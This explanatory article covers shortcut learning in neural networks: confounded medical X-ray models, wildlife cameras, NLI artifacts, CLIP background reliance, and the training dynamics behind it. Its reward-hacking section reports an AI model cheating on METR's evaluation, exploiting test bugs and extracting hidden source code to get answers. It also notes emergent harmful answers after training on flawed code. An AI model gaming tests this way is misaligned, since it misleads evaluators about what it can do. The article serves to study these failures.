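Calling a learned rule a shortcut is still not arbitrary, because once a model's makers have said what they want, whether the model does it is a matter of fact. But they often say it too late or too vaguely. Bell and Wang found that researchers who demand generalisation rarely specify to which data. No rule works on all possible data, so without such a limit every correlation would be spurious. Even "natural" changes could mean photographs from another city or from another continent, and a feature might still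 predict well in one and not the other.

Geirhos and colleagues consider complex intended solutions mostly impossible to write down, which is why people use machine learning. A model's makers can still commit in advance to specific changes the model must withstand. Otherwise, anyone can call a rule a shortcut after it fails, whatever caused the failure. Bell and Wang also cite a proposal that groups with different interests, including the model's users, should define the tests. That would help with the hiring tool, because its makers and the applicants it rejected might well disagree about its purpose.

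### Overfitting, reward hacking and misgeneralised goals

An overfitted model fails on new data from the training distribution, while a model that has learned a shortcut still does well on it. The same feature can lead to either. Suppose a classifier is trained on 20 photographs drawn at random from a large, varied collection, and every wolf in the sample happens to have snow behind it. If the classifier relies on the snow, it will fail on other photographs from the collection. This is overfitting, and a larger sample would probably fix it. If every wolf in the whole collection had snow behind it, the snow would be a shortcut. The classifier would do well on the other photographs, and a larger sample wouldn't help because it would contain the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

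In reward hacking, a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead paused the game so that it could not lose. They treat this as a kind of shortcut, but it differs from the wolf classifier's. The classifier earned its score with correct answers and its rule failed only on other photographs, whereas the Tetris program failed at the task in the same setting where it earned its score, because the reward was a faulty measure of the task.

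An evaluation by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, shows how much this can distort a measurement. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

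| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It also thought the wording of the instructions could affect how often a model cheats, so the rate does not depend only on the model.

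Goal misgeneralisation can occur even if the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent, a program that acts in an environment, that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a second program usually showed it the order, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then substituted a program that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following it and receiving penalties, even though it could observe its own reward. It still avoided obstacles as skilfully as before. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which Shah and colleagues count as a loss of capability rather than a wrong goal.

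The rules "follow the other program" and "visit the spheres in the right order" had led to the same behaviour in training, just as position and shape gave the same answers for the stars and moons. By the definition used here, the agent had learned a shortcut. Goal misgeneralisation also requires that the system remains capable of the intended task in the new setting but behaves as if it had another goal. Shah and colleagues apply the term to any learning system, whether or not it represents this goal internally. One could therefore say that the wolf classifier competently pursued the goal of detecting snow, but this adds little to calling its rule a shortcut.

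The distinction is more useful for agents, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do worse than one that does nothing. Following the wrong guide earned the agent a large negative total, while standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that the usual remedies can then backfire. An agent that better predicts the results of its actions will make fewer clumsy mistakes, but if it judges those results by the wrong standard, it will also be better at reaching the wrong goal. A wrong goal and a faulty reward can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that developers may specify a goal imperfectly, and the system may then generalise badly even from that.

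## Shortcuts found in medical, image and language models

The shortcuts described below arose unintentionally, whereas researchers deliberately trained the wolf classifier to rely on snow. Researchers found most of them by testing models on data that differed from the training data. Explanation methods exposed some other well-known cases, such as a horse detector that relied on a copyright tag. The earliest cases below, from 2018 and 2019, involve models that are long out of date.

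### Hospitals and scanners

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They wanted a neural network to recognise the shadows that pneumonia leaves in the lungs. They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

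About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones did. Across both collections, Mount Sinai therefore supplied roughly 92 per cent of the pneumonia cases and only 20 per cent of the other X-rays. Labelling every Mount Sinai X-ray and no NIH X-ray as pneumonia, without examining the lungs, would give an AUC of about 0.86.

A network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates between the two sources caused this gap, Zech and colleagues built training sets that varied only in those rates. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it had trained on. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the network's score rose on X-rays from those hospitals but not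 on those from Indiana. Another network, trained to identify the source of an X-ray, was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

The Indiana score of 0.815 is a better guide to how well the network recognised pneumonia than the earlier 0.931. The earlier score was inflated, because sorting by hospital alone gives 0.86, and a little skill at recognising pneumonia would be enough to raise that to 0.931. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that the network was worse at recognising pneumonia in Indiana.

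Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem within a single health system, in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*. They trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays. A network trained to detect fractures had an AUC of 0.78 on an ordinary test set. Networks could also identify the scanner model from the image (an AUC of 1.00) and, less reliably, whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority (0.79). Such details can predict a fracture because, for example, a patient who has just fallen may be X-rayed on a different machine from one with a sore hip.

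Badgeley and colleagues then chose test X-rays so that patients with and without fractures were alike in these respects. With patient traits such as age balanced, the AUC fell to 0.67. With the scanner and other hospital variables balanced too, it fell to 0.52, indistinguishable from guessing. Some of the lost performance had come from reasonable use of age, since older people break their hips more often and a doctor would take age into account. But a doctor who already knows the patient's age and treats the network's score as independent evidence counts the age twice.

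Systems for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays had the same problem. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites a finding by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee that these systems relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease, and so looked accurate until they were tested in new hospitals. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an unsuccessful attempt to remove the confounders in advance. The researchers avoided mixing X-rays of children with those of adults, avoided images copied from low-resolution PDFs, and cropped every picture to the lungs, but their networks still learned to distinguish the sources of the data. The researchers suggest that sicker patients may lie down for an X-ray while others stand, or that a COVID-19 ward may have had its own machine. Cropping the images would not remove either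 clue.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network to identify species in photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, each fixed in one place. They trained it on images from some of the 20 cameras, then tested it on new images from those cameras and on images from cameras in other places. It misclassified about 19 per cent of the animals in the familiar places and about 41 per cent in the new ones.

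A fixed camera takes thousands of pictures with nearly the same background, and some species visit one spot much more than another, so the background predicts the species. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to about 8 per cent in familiar places and 20 per cent in new ones, which was still more than twice as high. The little background left in the crops could explain some of this difference, but so could the lighting, distance and angle, which also change with a new camera. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the network depended on the place, but weaker evidence that it depended on the background.

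### Answering from one sentence of two

Natural language inference is the task of determining whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowdworkers read a caption and wrote a second sentence for each of the three cases. Given "A woman is playing a violin", a worker might write "A woman is making music", "Nobody is playing an instrument" and "A woman is performing for money".

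Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers often used words like "nobody" or "sleeping" to write a contradiction, vague words like "outdoors" for a sentence that followed from the caption, and an added purpose for a sentence that might or might not be true. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence got about 67 per cent of the SNLI test right, compared with about 34 per cent for always giving the most common answer. It got about 53 per cent on MultiNLI, a more varied dataset. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used ten datasets to test a model that also saw only the second sentence. It beat the most common answer on several of them, by a wide margin on SNLI.

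A model that sees only one sentence can't be doing the task, so these results prove that the shortcut was available, but not that models given both sentences used it. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues tested leading models on only the pairs that the one-sentence classifier had got wrong. The models' accuracy fell from about 85 per cent on the whole test to about 70 per cent on these pairs. Part of this fall could be because pairs without giveaway words are also harder to reason about. But 70 per cent is far above guessing, so the models had also learned something about the relation between the sentences.

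### The tank story

People often introduce shortcuts with an older story in which the army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did perfectly on photographs held back from training but was useless in the field. Someone then noticed that the pictures with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

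No one has traced the experiment. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart already called the story a legend when they told it in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992). The essayist Gwern Branwen collected many versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The versions differ on which pictures were sunny, how the mistake was discovered and whose army was involved, and none leads back to a report by the people who did the work. In 1964, Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall did describe a system for finding tanks in aerial photographs, but their paper contains no such failure.

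The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later suggested where the story might have come from. He recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that distinguished a picture of a field with tanks from a picture of the same field without them. Fredkin objected that one picture was plainly sunnier than the other, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. If he remembered correctly, the story began as a reasonable objection that nobody tested, and people came to repeat it as a result. Unlike the hospital and wildlife cases, it therefore provides no evidence of how often such failures occur.

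### Does scale help?

The networks in these early cases were small by current standards and learned from at most a few hundred thousand examples. Billions of training pictures might include enough cows on beaches for a model to stop relying on the grass. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, gave early support to this idea. Its two networks, one for images and one for text, were trained to match pictures from the web with their captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with one phrase for each class, such as "A photo of a flamingo", and picks the closest match. Without any further training, it did much better than earlier models on several standard tests with changed images.

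Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, pointed out that researchers had designed those tests around the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet, and that CLIP might have different ones. They collected recent photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They looked for species that one CLIP model recognised much better against one background than another. Their test set, CounterAnimal, has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs on the background where the model did better and 5,926 on the other. The model recognised 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow but 70.9 per cent on grass, and 87.8 per cent of vultures against the sky but 41.8 per cent in trees.

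Every other CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tried also did worse on the second set. The table shows some of their results, for models ranging from roughly 150 million parameters (ViT-B/16) to about 2.5 billion (ViT-bigG/14). LAION-2B contains about five times as many pictures as LAION-400M. DataComp-1B was filtered much more strictly.

| Model | Training data | Favourable background | Unfavourable background | Drop in points |
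|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

Larger models and filtered data roughly halved the drop, while five times as much data of the same kind hardly changed it. That makes sense if the extra photographs show polar bears on snow as often as the original ones did.

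Whether the weakness shrank depends partly on whether one counts correct answers or errors. The smaller LAION-2B model made 1.7 times as many errors on the unfavourable backgrounds as on the favourable ones, and the largest made 1.9 times as many, although it made fewer errors on both. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold under a measure that adjusts for a model's overall accuracy.

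Models trained on ImageNet, which is far smaller than CLIP's training set, often had smaller drops than CLIP models. The largest ConvNext, a newer design, lost only 7.7 points. This doesn't show that ImageNet models are generally more robust, because Wang and colleagues had used a CLIP model to choose the species and backgrounds. A test built around the mistakes of one family of models tends to be hardest for that family, a problem they had also identified in the older tests.

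Factors other than the background may also explain part of the drop. A vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree is sitting with them folded, so the two sets differ in the bird's shape as well as the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this by isolating the animal and masking the background. For two of the better CLIP models, the drops stayed at around 10 and 6 points with or without the masking. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) likewise attributes much of the loss on CounterAnimal to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture and confusion between similar species. CounterAnimal therefore gives an upper estimate of how much these models depend on the background.

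*From What to How* (2025) took the opposite approach, using pictures that contain a misleading cue but not the object. It measured how well models separate pictures of a class from these distractors. Larger CLIP models consistently did better, which supports the view that scale helps. But CLIP did worse than ordinary classifiers when the name of a class was ambiguous (a "crane" can be a bird or a machine) or when the picture contained misleading text.

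### Chatbots that see

Multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures, usually contain an image network like CLIP's. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automatically searches for the cues these models rely on. For each kind of object, GPT-4 suggests 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and filters discard unsuitable suggestions. For each remaining cue, an object detector ranks a large set of photographs by how clearly the cue is present. The model being tested then has to say whether the object is in the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking, and the search reports the cue with the largest effect on its answers.

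The table gives the results for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The first two columns of figures show how often the models recognised an object that was there, and the last two show how often they reported one that wasn't.

| Model | Object recognised, cue present | Object recognised, cue absent | False report, cue present | False report, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
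| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The missed objects are open to the same doubt as the vultures, since a fire hydrant in a warehouse may be unusual in other ways. The false reports are better evidence. A bird feeder is enough to make a model report a bird that isn't there, which is harmful reliance even by the strict criterion of *Spawrious*. However, some of the objects counted as absent may have been in the picture, because people who label photographs overlook things. Hosseini and colleagues left out three kinds of object for this reason. Reporting only the strongest cue for each object also makes the figures larger than they would be for a typical cue.

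Qwen3.5, from February 2026, is the newest model in the table. It did better on COCO than Qwen2-VL, an earlier model of similar size from the same company, but worse on a set of ImageNet classes. There, removing the cue lowered its recognition by 13.8 points, against 6.7 for the older model, and with the cue present it falsely reported 18.8 per cent of absent objects, against 12.1. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method isn't suited to ranking models, because it looks for strong cues and may miss the strongest. The comparison therefore shows that the problem persists in the newer model, but doesn't establish that the model has improved. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also treats reliance on the background as a continuing problem in models up to Qwen3.5. It proposes further training to suppress answers based on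 context alone, and reports fewer invented objects with little loss of general performance in most tests.

Instructions were a poor remedy. When Hosseini and colleagues told three of the models to concentrate on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds, all three reported absent objects more often in the presence of the cue. LLaVA's rate rose from 12.5 to 24.6 per cent. Asking the models to describe the picture first reduced false reports in all three, but LLaVA then recognised only 72 per cent of the objects that appeared without their usual cue, down from 85 per cent.

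All five models are small, so they are a weak guide to the largest systems. Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *TopoPerception*, tested leading models of their time, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They generated maze-like images and asked how the whole figure was connected, which no small part of it reveals. At the easiest level, the best model got 33.3 per cent right, no better than guessing among the three possible categories. Zhou and colleagues infer that tests with ordinary photographs overestimate how well models see, because a model can often answer from one telling detail. The result is consistent with heavy use of local cues, but failing when no such cue is available doesn't show that a model relies on them elsewhere. Newer models may do better.

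### Traces of the camera

Hosseini and colleagues found the same dependence on cues when they tested a multimodal model's image network on its own. Such networks, called vision encoders, turn a picture into a list of numbers that other programs use. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues asked in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) whether that list also records things a person can't see, such as the make of the camera or the amount of JPEG compression.

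Ramos and colleagues hid the middle 95 per cent of each photograph, so that little of its subject remained, and trained a simple classifier to name the camera's manufacturer from an image encoder's output. With nine manufacturers, guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. The classifier was right more than 20 per cent of the time with every encoder trained on captions, as CLIP is, and more than 30 per cent with some. To see whether this matters, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, with a modern smartphone and with an older digital camera. Given one picture, the encoder had to find the other picture of the same subject in a collection. When the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the first picture, a model that was otherwise nearly perfect could find the match less than 85 per cent of the time, because it sometimes chose a picture of a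 different subject taken with that type of camera.

Ramos and colleagues created this conflict deliberately. In a related test with JPEG compression, varying the compression at random lowered accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell much more when a picture's compression matched that of pictures from the wrong classes and differed from that of pictures from the right class.

One explanation, suggested by the hospital studies, is that the camera helps predict the subject. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Invisible Shortcuts*. Among about 40 million web pictures that still carried their camera settings, photographs of football had longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, as expected when the photographer is far from the players. In ImageNet the association between class and JPEG settings is weak, at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers strengthened it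 by giving each class its own compression setting, applying it to a chosen share of the class's images and compressing the rest at random. The larger that share, the more the trained network's judgements depended on compression. When there was no association, its output contained almost no information about the compression.

Stojnić and colleagues manipulated only the compression, but the network also became better at detecting resizing and the make of the camera. It seems to have learned to pick up faint traces in general. Networks that do this are better at spotting computer-generated pictures.

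Two methods can reduce this dependence. Training a network on copies of its pictures with blur, altered colours or no colour made it much less sensitive to the camera and the compression. Its accuracy on a test of sketches rose from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent, though some of that gain may be unrelated to cameras, since a network trained on grey pictures should do better on pencil drawings anyway. This objection applies less to the second method, in which Stojnić and colleagues left trained encoders unchanged and added one layer, trained to hide only the JPEG settings. The layer also hid other kinds of traces. In many cases it improved accuracy on sketches, artworks and corrupted photographs, most of all for the encoders that had been most sensitive, but it sometimes made less sensitive ones slightly worse.

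## Why training settles on the shortcut

A network that learns to recognise hospitals instead of pneumonia gets the same kind of training as one that works as intended. The problem could lie in the objective, the data or the learner (the network and the algorithm that adjusts it). Which one it is depends largely on how well each cue predicts the label during training.

Suppose a network has to tell wolves from huskies in a large set of photographs, with equal numbers of each. It can use two cues: the animal's shape and snow in the background, which suggests a wolf. The table shows three versions of the training data.

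| Case | Snow matches the label | Shape matches the label | Rule with the lowest training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | Uses both cues, but follows snow when they conflict |
| B | 100% | 100% | Snow, shape or a mixture |
| C | 95% | 100% | Shape |

### Case A: snow is the better clue

In case A, the network can read the shape correctly only 85 per cent of the time, perhaps because many of the photographs are blurred. Suppose also that the two cues go wrong independently of each other within each class. The best possible classifier then adds up the evidence from both, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of how many times likelier one animal is than the other):

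snow: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

shape: ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73

When the cues agree, the classifier gives their shared answer a probability of 99 per cent. When they conflict, as they do in 18.5 per cent of the photographs, it gives the answer that snow suggests a probability of 77 per cent. It therefore always follows the snow cue, which makes it 95 per cent accurate in training but only 50 per cent accurate in places where snow is equally common behind both animals. A rule based on shape alone would be 85 per cent accurate in both settings. More photographs of the same kind or a better algorithm wouldn't help, because the classifier already makes the best possible use of the two cues.

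D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. They mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the pictures didn't show, so the most accurate classifier for those pictures would use the ink. In practice, the classifier is supposed to help doctors judge a lesion before they have marked it. The pneumonia network is probably another example, since identifying the hospital improved its score on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on.

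Researchers often create case A with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that recognised every digit correctly would score only 75 per cent. In training, colour matches the label 90 per cent of the time in one part of the data and 80 per cent in the other. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary network on both parts together. It scored 91.1 per cent in training, which is more than colour and shape can explain, so it must also have memorised some of the wrong labels. On test images whose colour matched the label only 10 per cent of the time, it scored 23.7 per cent.

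Colour was the better predictor, so even a flawless learner would have followed it. Pezeshki and colleagues instead attribute this result to a flaw in how networks learn. Their modified training method reached 68.4 per cent accuracy on the test images, but its training accuracy fell to 70.0 per cent. It did better on the test because it gave up some of what the original objective rewarded. They acknowledge that they tuned all the methods using the test images.

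### Case B: the data cannot decide

Blurred photographs and wrong labels are the exception. D'Amour and colleagues point out that in many perception tasks, the intended features determine the label almost with certainty. If snow is also a perfect cue, a rule based on snow and a rule based on the animal can reach the same training loss. Both cues were reliable in the 20 photographs that Ribeiro and colleagues picked for their wolf classifier.

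D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do about equally well on an in-distribution test. They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, which has two unknowns, the rate of transmission β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, but the share of the population infected at the same time peaks at 30 per cent with the first pair and under 5 per cent with the second.

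D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. The table shows how the copies did on ordinary ImageNet pictures, altered versions of those pictures, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings.

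| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

The copies' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict which copies would do best on the altered ones. But the spread was only 2.4 points, while every copy's accuracy fell by roughly 56 points. The random choices therefore explain the differences between copies, but not the large drop they shared. D'Amour and colleagues caution that changing the seed explores only a few of the models that training could produce.

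D'Amour and colleagues found larger differences when they tested language models. They trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch and then adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models did about equally well, scoring between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these leanings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. Some models therefore relied on gender much more than others, although nothing in the training objective favoured either kind.

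Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent example in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. When Betley and colleagues trained a language model further on code with hidden security flaws, it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Another language model, told to hide the flaws as a malicious programmer would, had written the training examples. Every example therefore contained both flawed code and a malicious character, and training could not separate them. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as teaching material, the harmful answers did not appear.

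Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the malicious character because the character is more surprising than the code, and surprising text causes larger changes to the parameters. They assumed this in their theory and did not measure it directly. When they blocked changes along the direction they had identified with the character, a model with 32 billion parameters stopped giving harmful answers but kept 98 per cent of what it had learned about the task, so it evidently didn't need the character to learn the task.

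D'Amour and colleagues reason that if the objective forced models to use a shortcut, identically trained models would all have the same fault, so differences between them point to underspecification. But a shared fault doesn't show that the objective forced it, because models may also all have the same fault in case B if something in the learner breaks the tie the same way every time.

### Simplicity bias

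Training tends to find simple rules even when more complex ones are available, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested it on artificial data in which they could measure simplicity exactly. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was negative for one class and positive for the other, so a single cut separated the classes. Each of the other 49 also determined the class perfectly, but its values alternated between the classes in five bands, so separating the classes took four cuts.

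The networks used only the simple cue, the first of the 50 numbers in each example. When Shah and colleagues shuffled that number between examples, the networks did no better than guessing, but their accuracy did not change when the other 49 were shuffled. Networks trained without the simple cue learned the complex cues perfectly, so the complex cues were not too hard to learn.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a small network with one simple cue, one cue in three bands and many irrelevant inputs. If the network has k hidden units and d inputs, then after training the weights have roughly these sizes:

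weight on the simple cue ≈ 2/√k

weight on the three-band cue ≤ a constant × 1/(√(dk) × log d)

The first is larger by a factor of at least about √d, and the second has hardly moved from its random starting value. This is because, in the three-band cue, one class has the value 0 and the other has −1 or +1. If −1 and +1 are equally common, the cue averages 0 in both classes, so an early training step that responds to differences between the averages gets no signal from it.

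For a more realistic test, Shah and colleagues joined pairs of pictures, one above the other. One class had a handwritten 0 with a car from CIFAR-10, and the other had a 1 with a truck. Four well-known image networks all learned the digits and ignored the vehicles. This isn't quite case B, because a network trained on the vehicles alone got 95.4 per cent, so the digits were slightly more reliable as well as simpler. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports, based on an analysis of networks' strongest components, that they can learn to respond to the vehicles, so "ignored" may be too strong.

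Morwani, Batra and colleagues note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that the early demonstrations used partly artificial data because researchers had no general definition of a feature. The lack of a definition also makes the results hard to apply to photographs. Snow seems simpler than a wolf's shape, but nobody can count the cuts needed to separate wolves from huskies by shape.

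### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is one mechanism that could produce simplicity bias. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues developed the idea into a general theory.

Training's tendency to settle on the shortcut depends on cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use. With two classes, the loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, the model's output counted as positive if it favours the right class and negative if it favours the wrong one. The example affects the parameters in proportion to the slope of this curve, whose size is 1/(1 + e^m). When the model is undecided (m = 0), the slope is 0.5. At m = 5 it is about 0.007, so an example the model already gets right by this margin has almost no further effect.

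In case B, snow and shape are both perfect cues. Suppose the snow feature has three times the numerical value of the shape feature because snow fills more of the picture. In a linear model whose two weights start at zero, each training step then changes the snow weight three times as much as the shape weight. Since the snow feature is also three times as large, snow contributes nine times as much as shape to the margin. When the margin reaches 5, snow accounts for 4.5 of it and shape for 0.5, and training has nearly stopped. Without the snow cue, training would have continued until shape supplied the whole 5. For a wolf on grass, the margin is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, so the model assigns a 98 per cent probability to husky.

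Pezeshki and colleagues proved that a stronger feature can reduce what a network learns about a weaker one. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂* is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening the first feature weakens the trained network's response to the second. The proof covers two classes and two overlapping features in a very wide network, which behaves almost like a linear model. Pezeshki and colleagues also saw the effect in an ordinary small network that had to separate two sets of points. At first no straight line could separate the sets, and the network used both coordinates. After a slight shift made a straight line possible, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, even though this left a very narrow gap between the classes. Longer training and the usual measures against overfitting made no difference.

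Relying on the strongest features may sometimes be an advantage. If those features also hold in new data, a network that ignores the weaker ones is less likely to overfit. Pezeshki and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why large networks generalise as well as they do.

### Case C: the better cue loses

If shape is always right and snow is right only 95 per cent of the time, a learner that found the rule with the lowest loss would use shape. Shah and colleagues tested a similar case by making their simple cue 95 per cent reliable while every complex cue, now with seven bands, remained always right. The networks still used only the simple cue. They got about 95 per cent of new examples right when 100 per cent was possible, and trying many training settings did not help.

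Unlike most shortcuts, this one lowered accuracy on an in-distribution test. Anyone who knew that a perfect score was possible would notice the problem. But with real photographs, nobody knows the best possible score, so 95 per cent might look like a success.

Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks in which a linear classifier could predict every label from the intended cue alone, while the spurious cue predicted the labels imperfectly. Linear classifiers trained on these tasks still came to rely on the spurious cue, for two reasons.

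The first is what they call geometric skew. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent gradually approaches the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more examples requires larger weights, probably because a larger set contains more difficult ones. In a set of 1,000 photographs in case C, a classifier that uses only shape must fit all 1,000 by shape. If it also uses snow, snow provides much of the margin for 950 of them, and the shape weights mainly have to fit the 50 exceptions. Using both can therefore require smaller weights overall.

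Let r be the size of the shape weights needed to fit only the exceptions, divided by the size needed to fit everything. If the snow feature is +1 or −1, its weight w in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If there are few exceptions and r is 0.04, the snow weight is at least 0.6. Replacing snow with grass then lowers a wolf's margin by at least 1.2, so a wolf that the classifier barely got right, with a margin of 1, is misclassified as a husky. If the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole set, r is 1 and the snow weight is at most 0.

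The second reason, statistical skew, applies even if the max-margin classifier would ignore snow, because training stops long before it gets there. Consider the simplest version of case C, in which both features are +1 or −1, and let a be the weight on shape and b the weight on snow. Nagarajan and colleagues used the exponential loss, e^(−m), which behaves much like cross-entropy. The average loss is then

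0.95 × e^(−(a + b)) + 0.05 × e^(−(a − b))

At the start, every example counts equally, so training increases the shape weight, a, at a rate of 1 and the snow weight, b, at a rate of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The snow weight levels off at about 1.47, where the effect of the exceptions balances that of the other photographs. The shape weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the training time. The snow weight is 24 per cent as large as the shape weight after 1,000 units of time, and 11 per cent as large after a million. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the influence of the spurious cue fades at this slow rate in a much wider range of tasks, and that it fades more slowly when the cue was more reliable in training.

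In this example, the shape weight is always larger than the snow weight, so the classifier would still recognise a wolf on grass. The snow weight causes mistakes only if the shape is faint or the background is unusually strong. Statistical skew therefore makes a model more fragile but doesn't necessarily make it fail.

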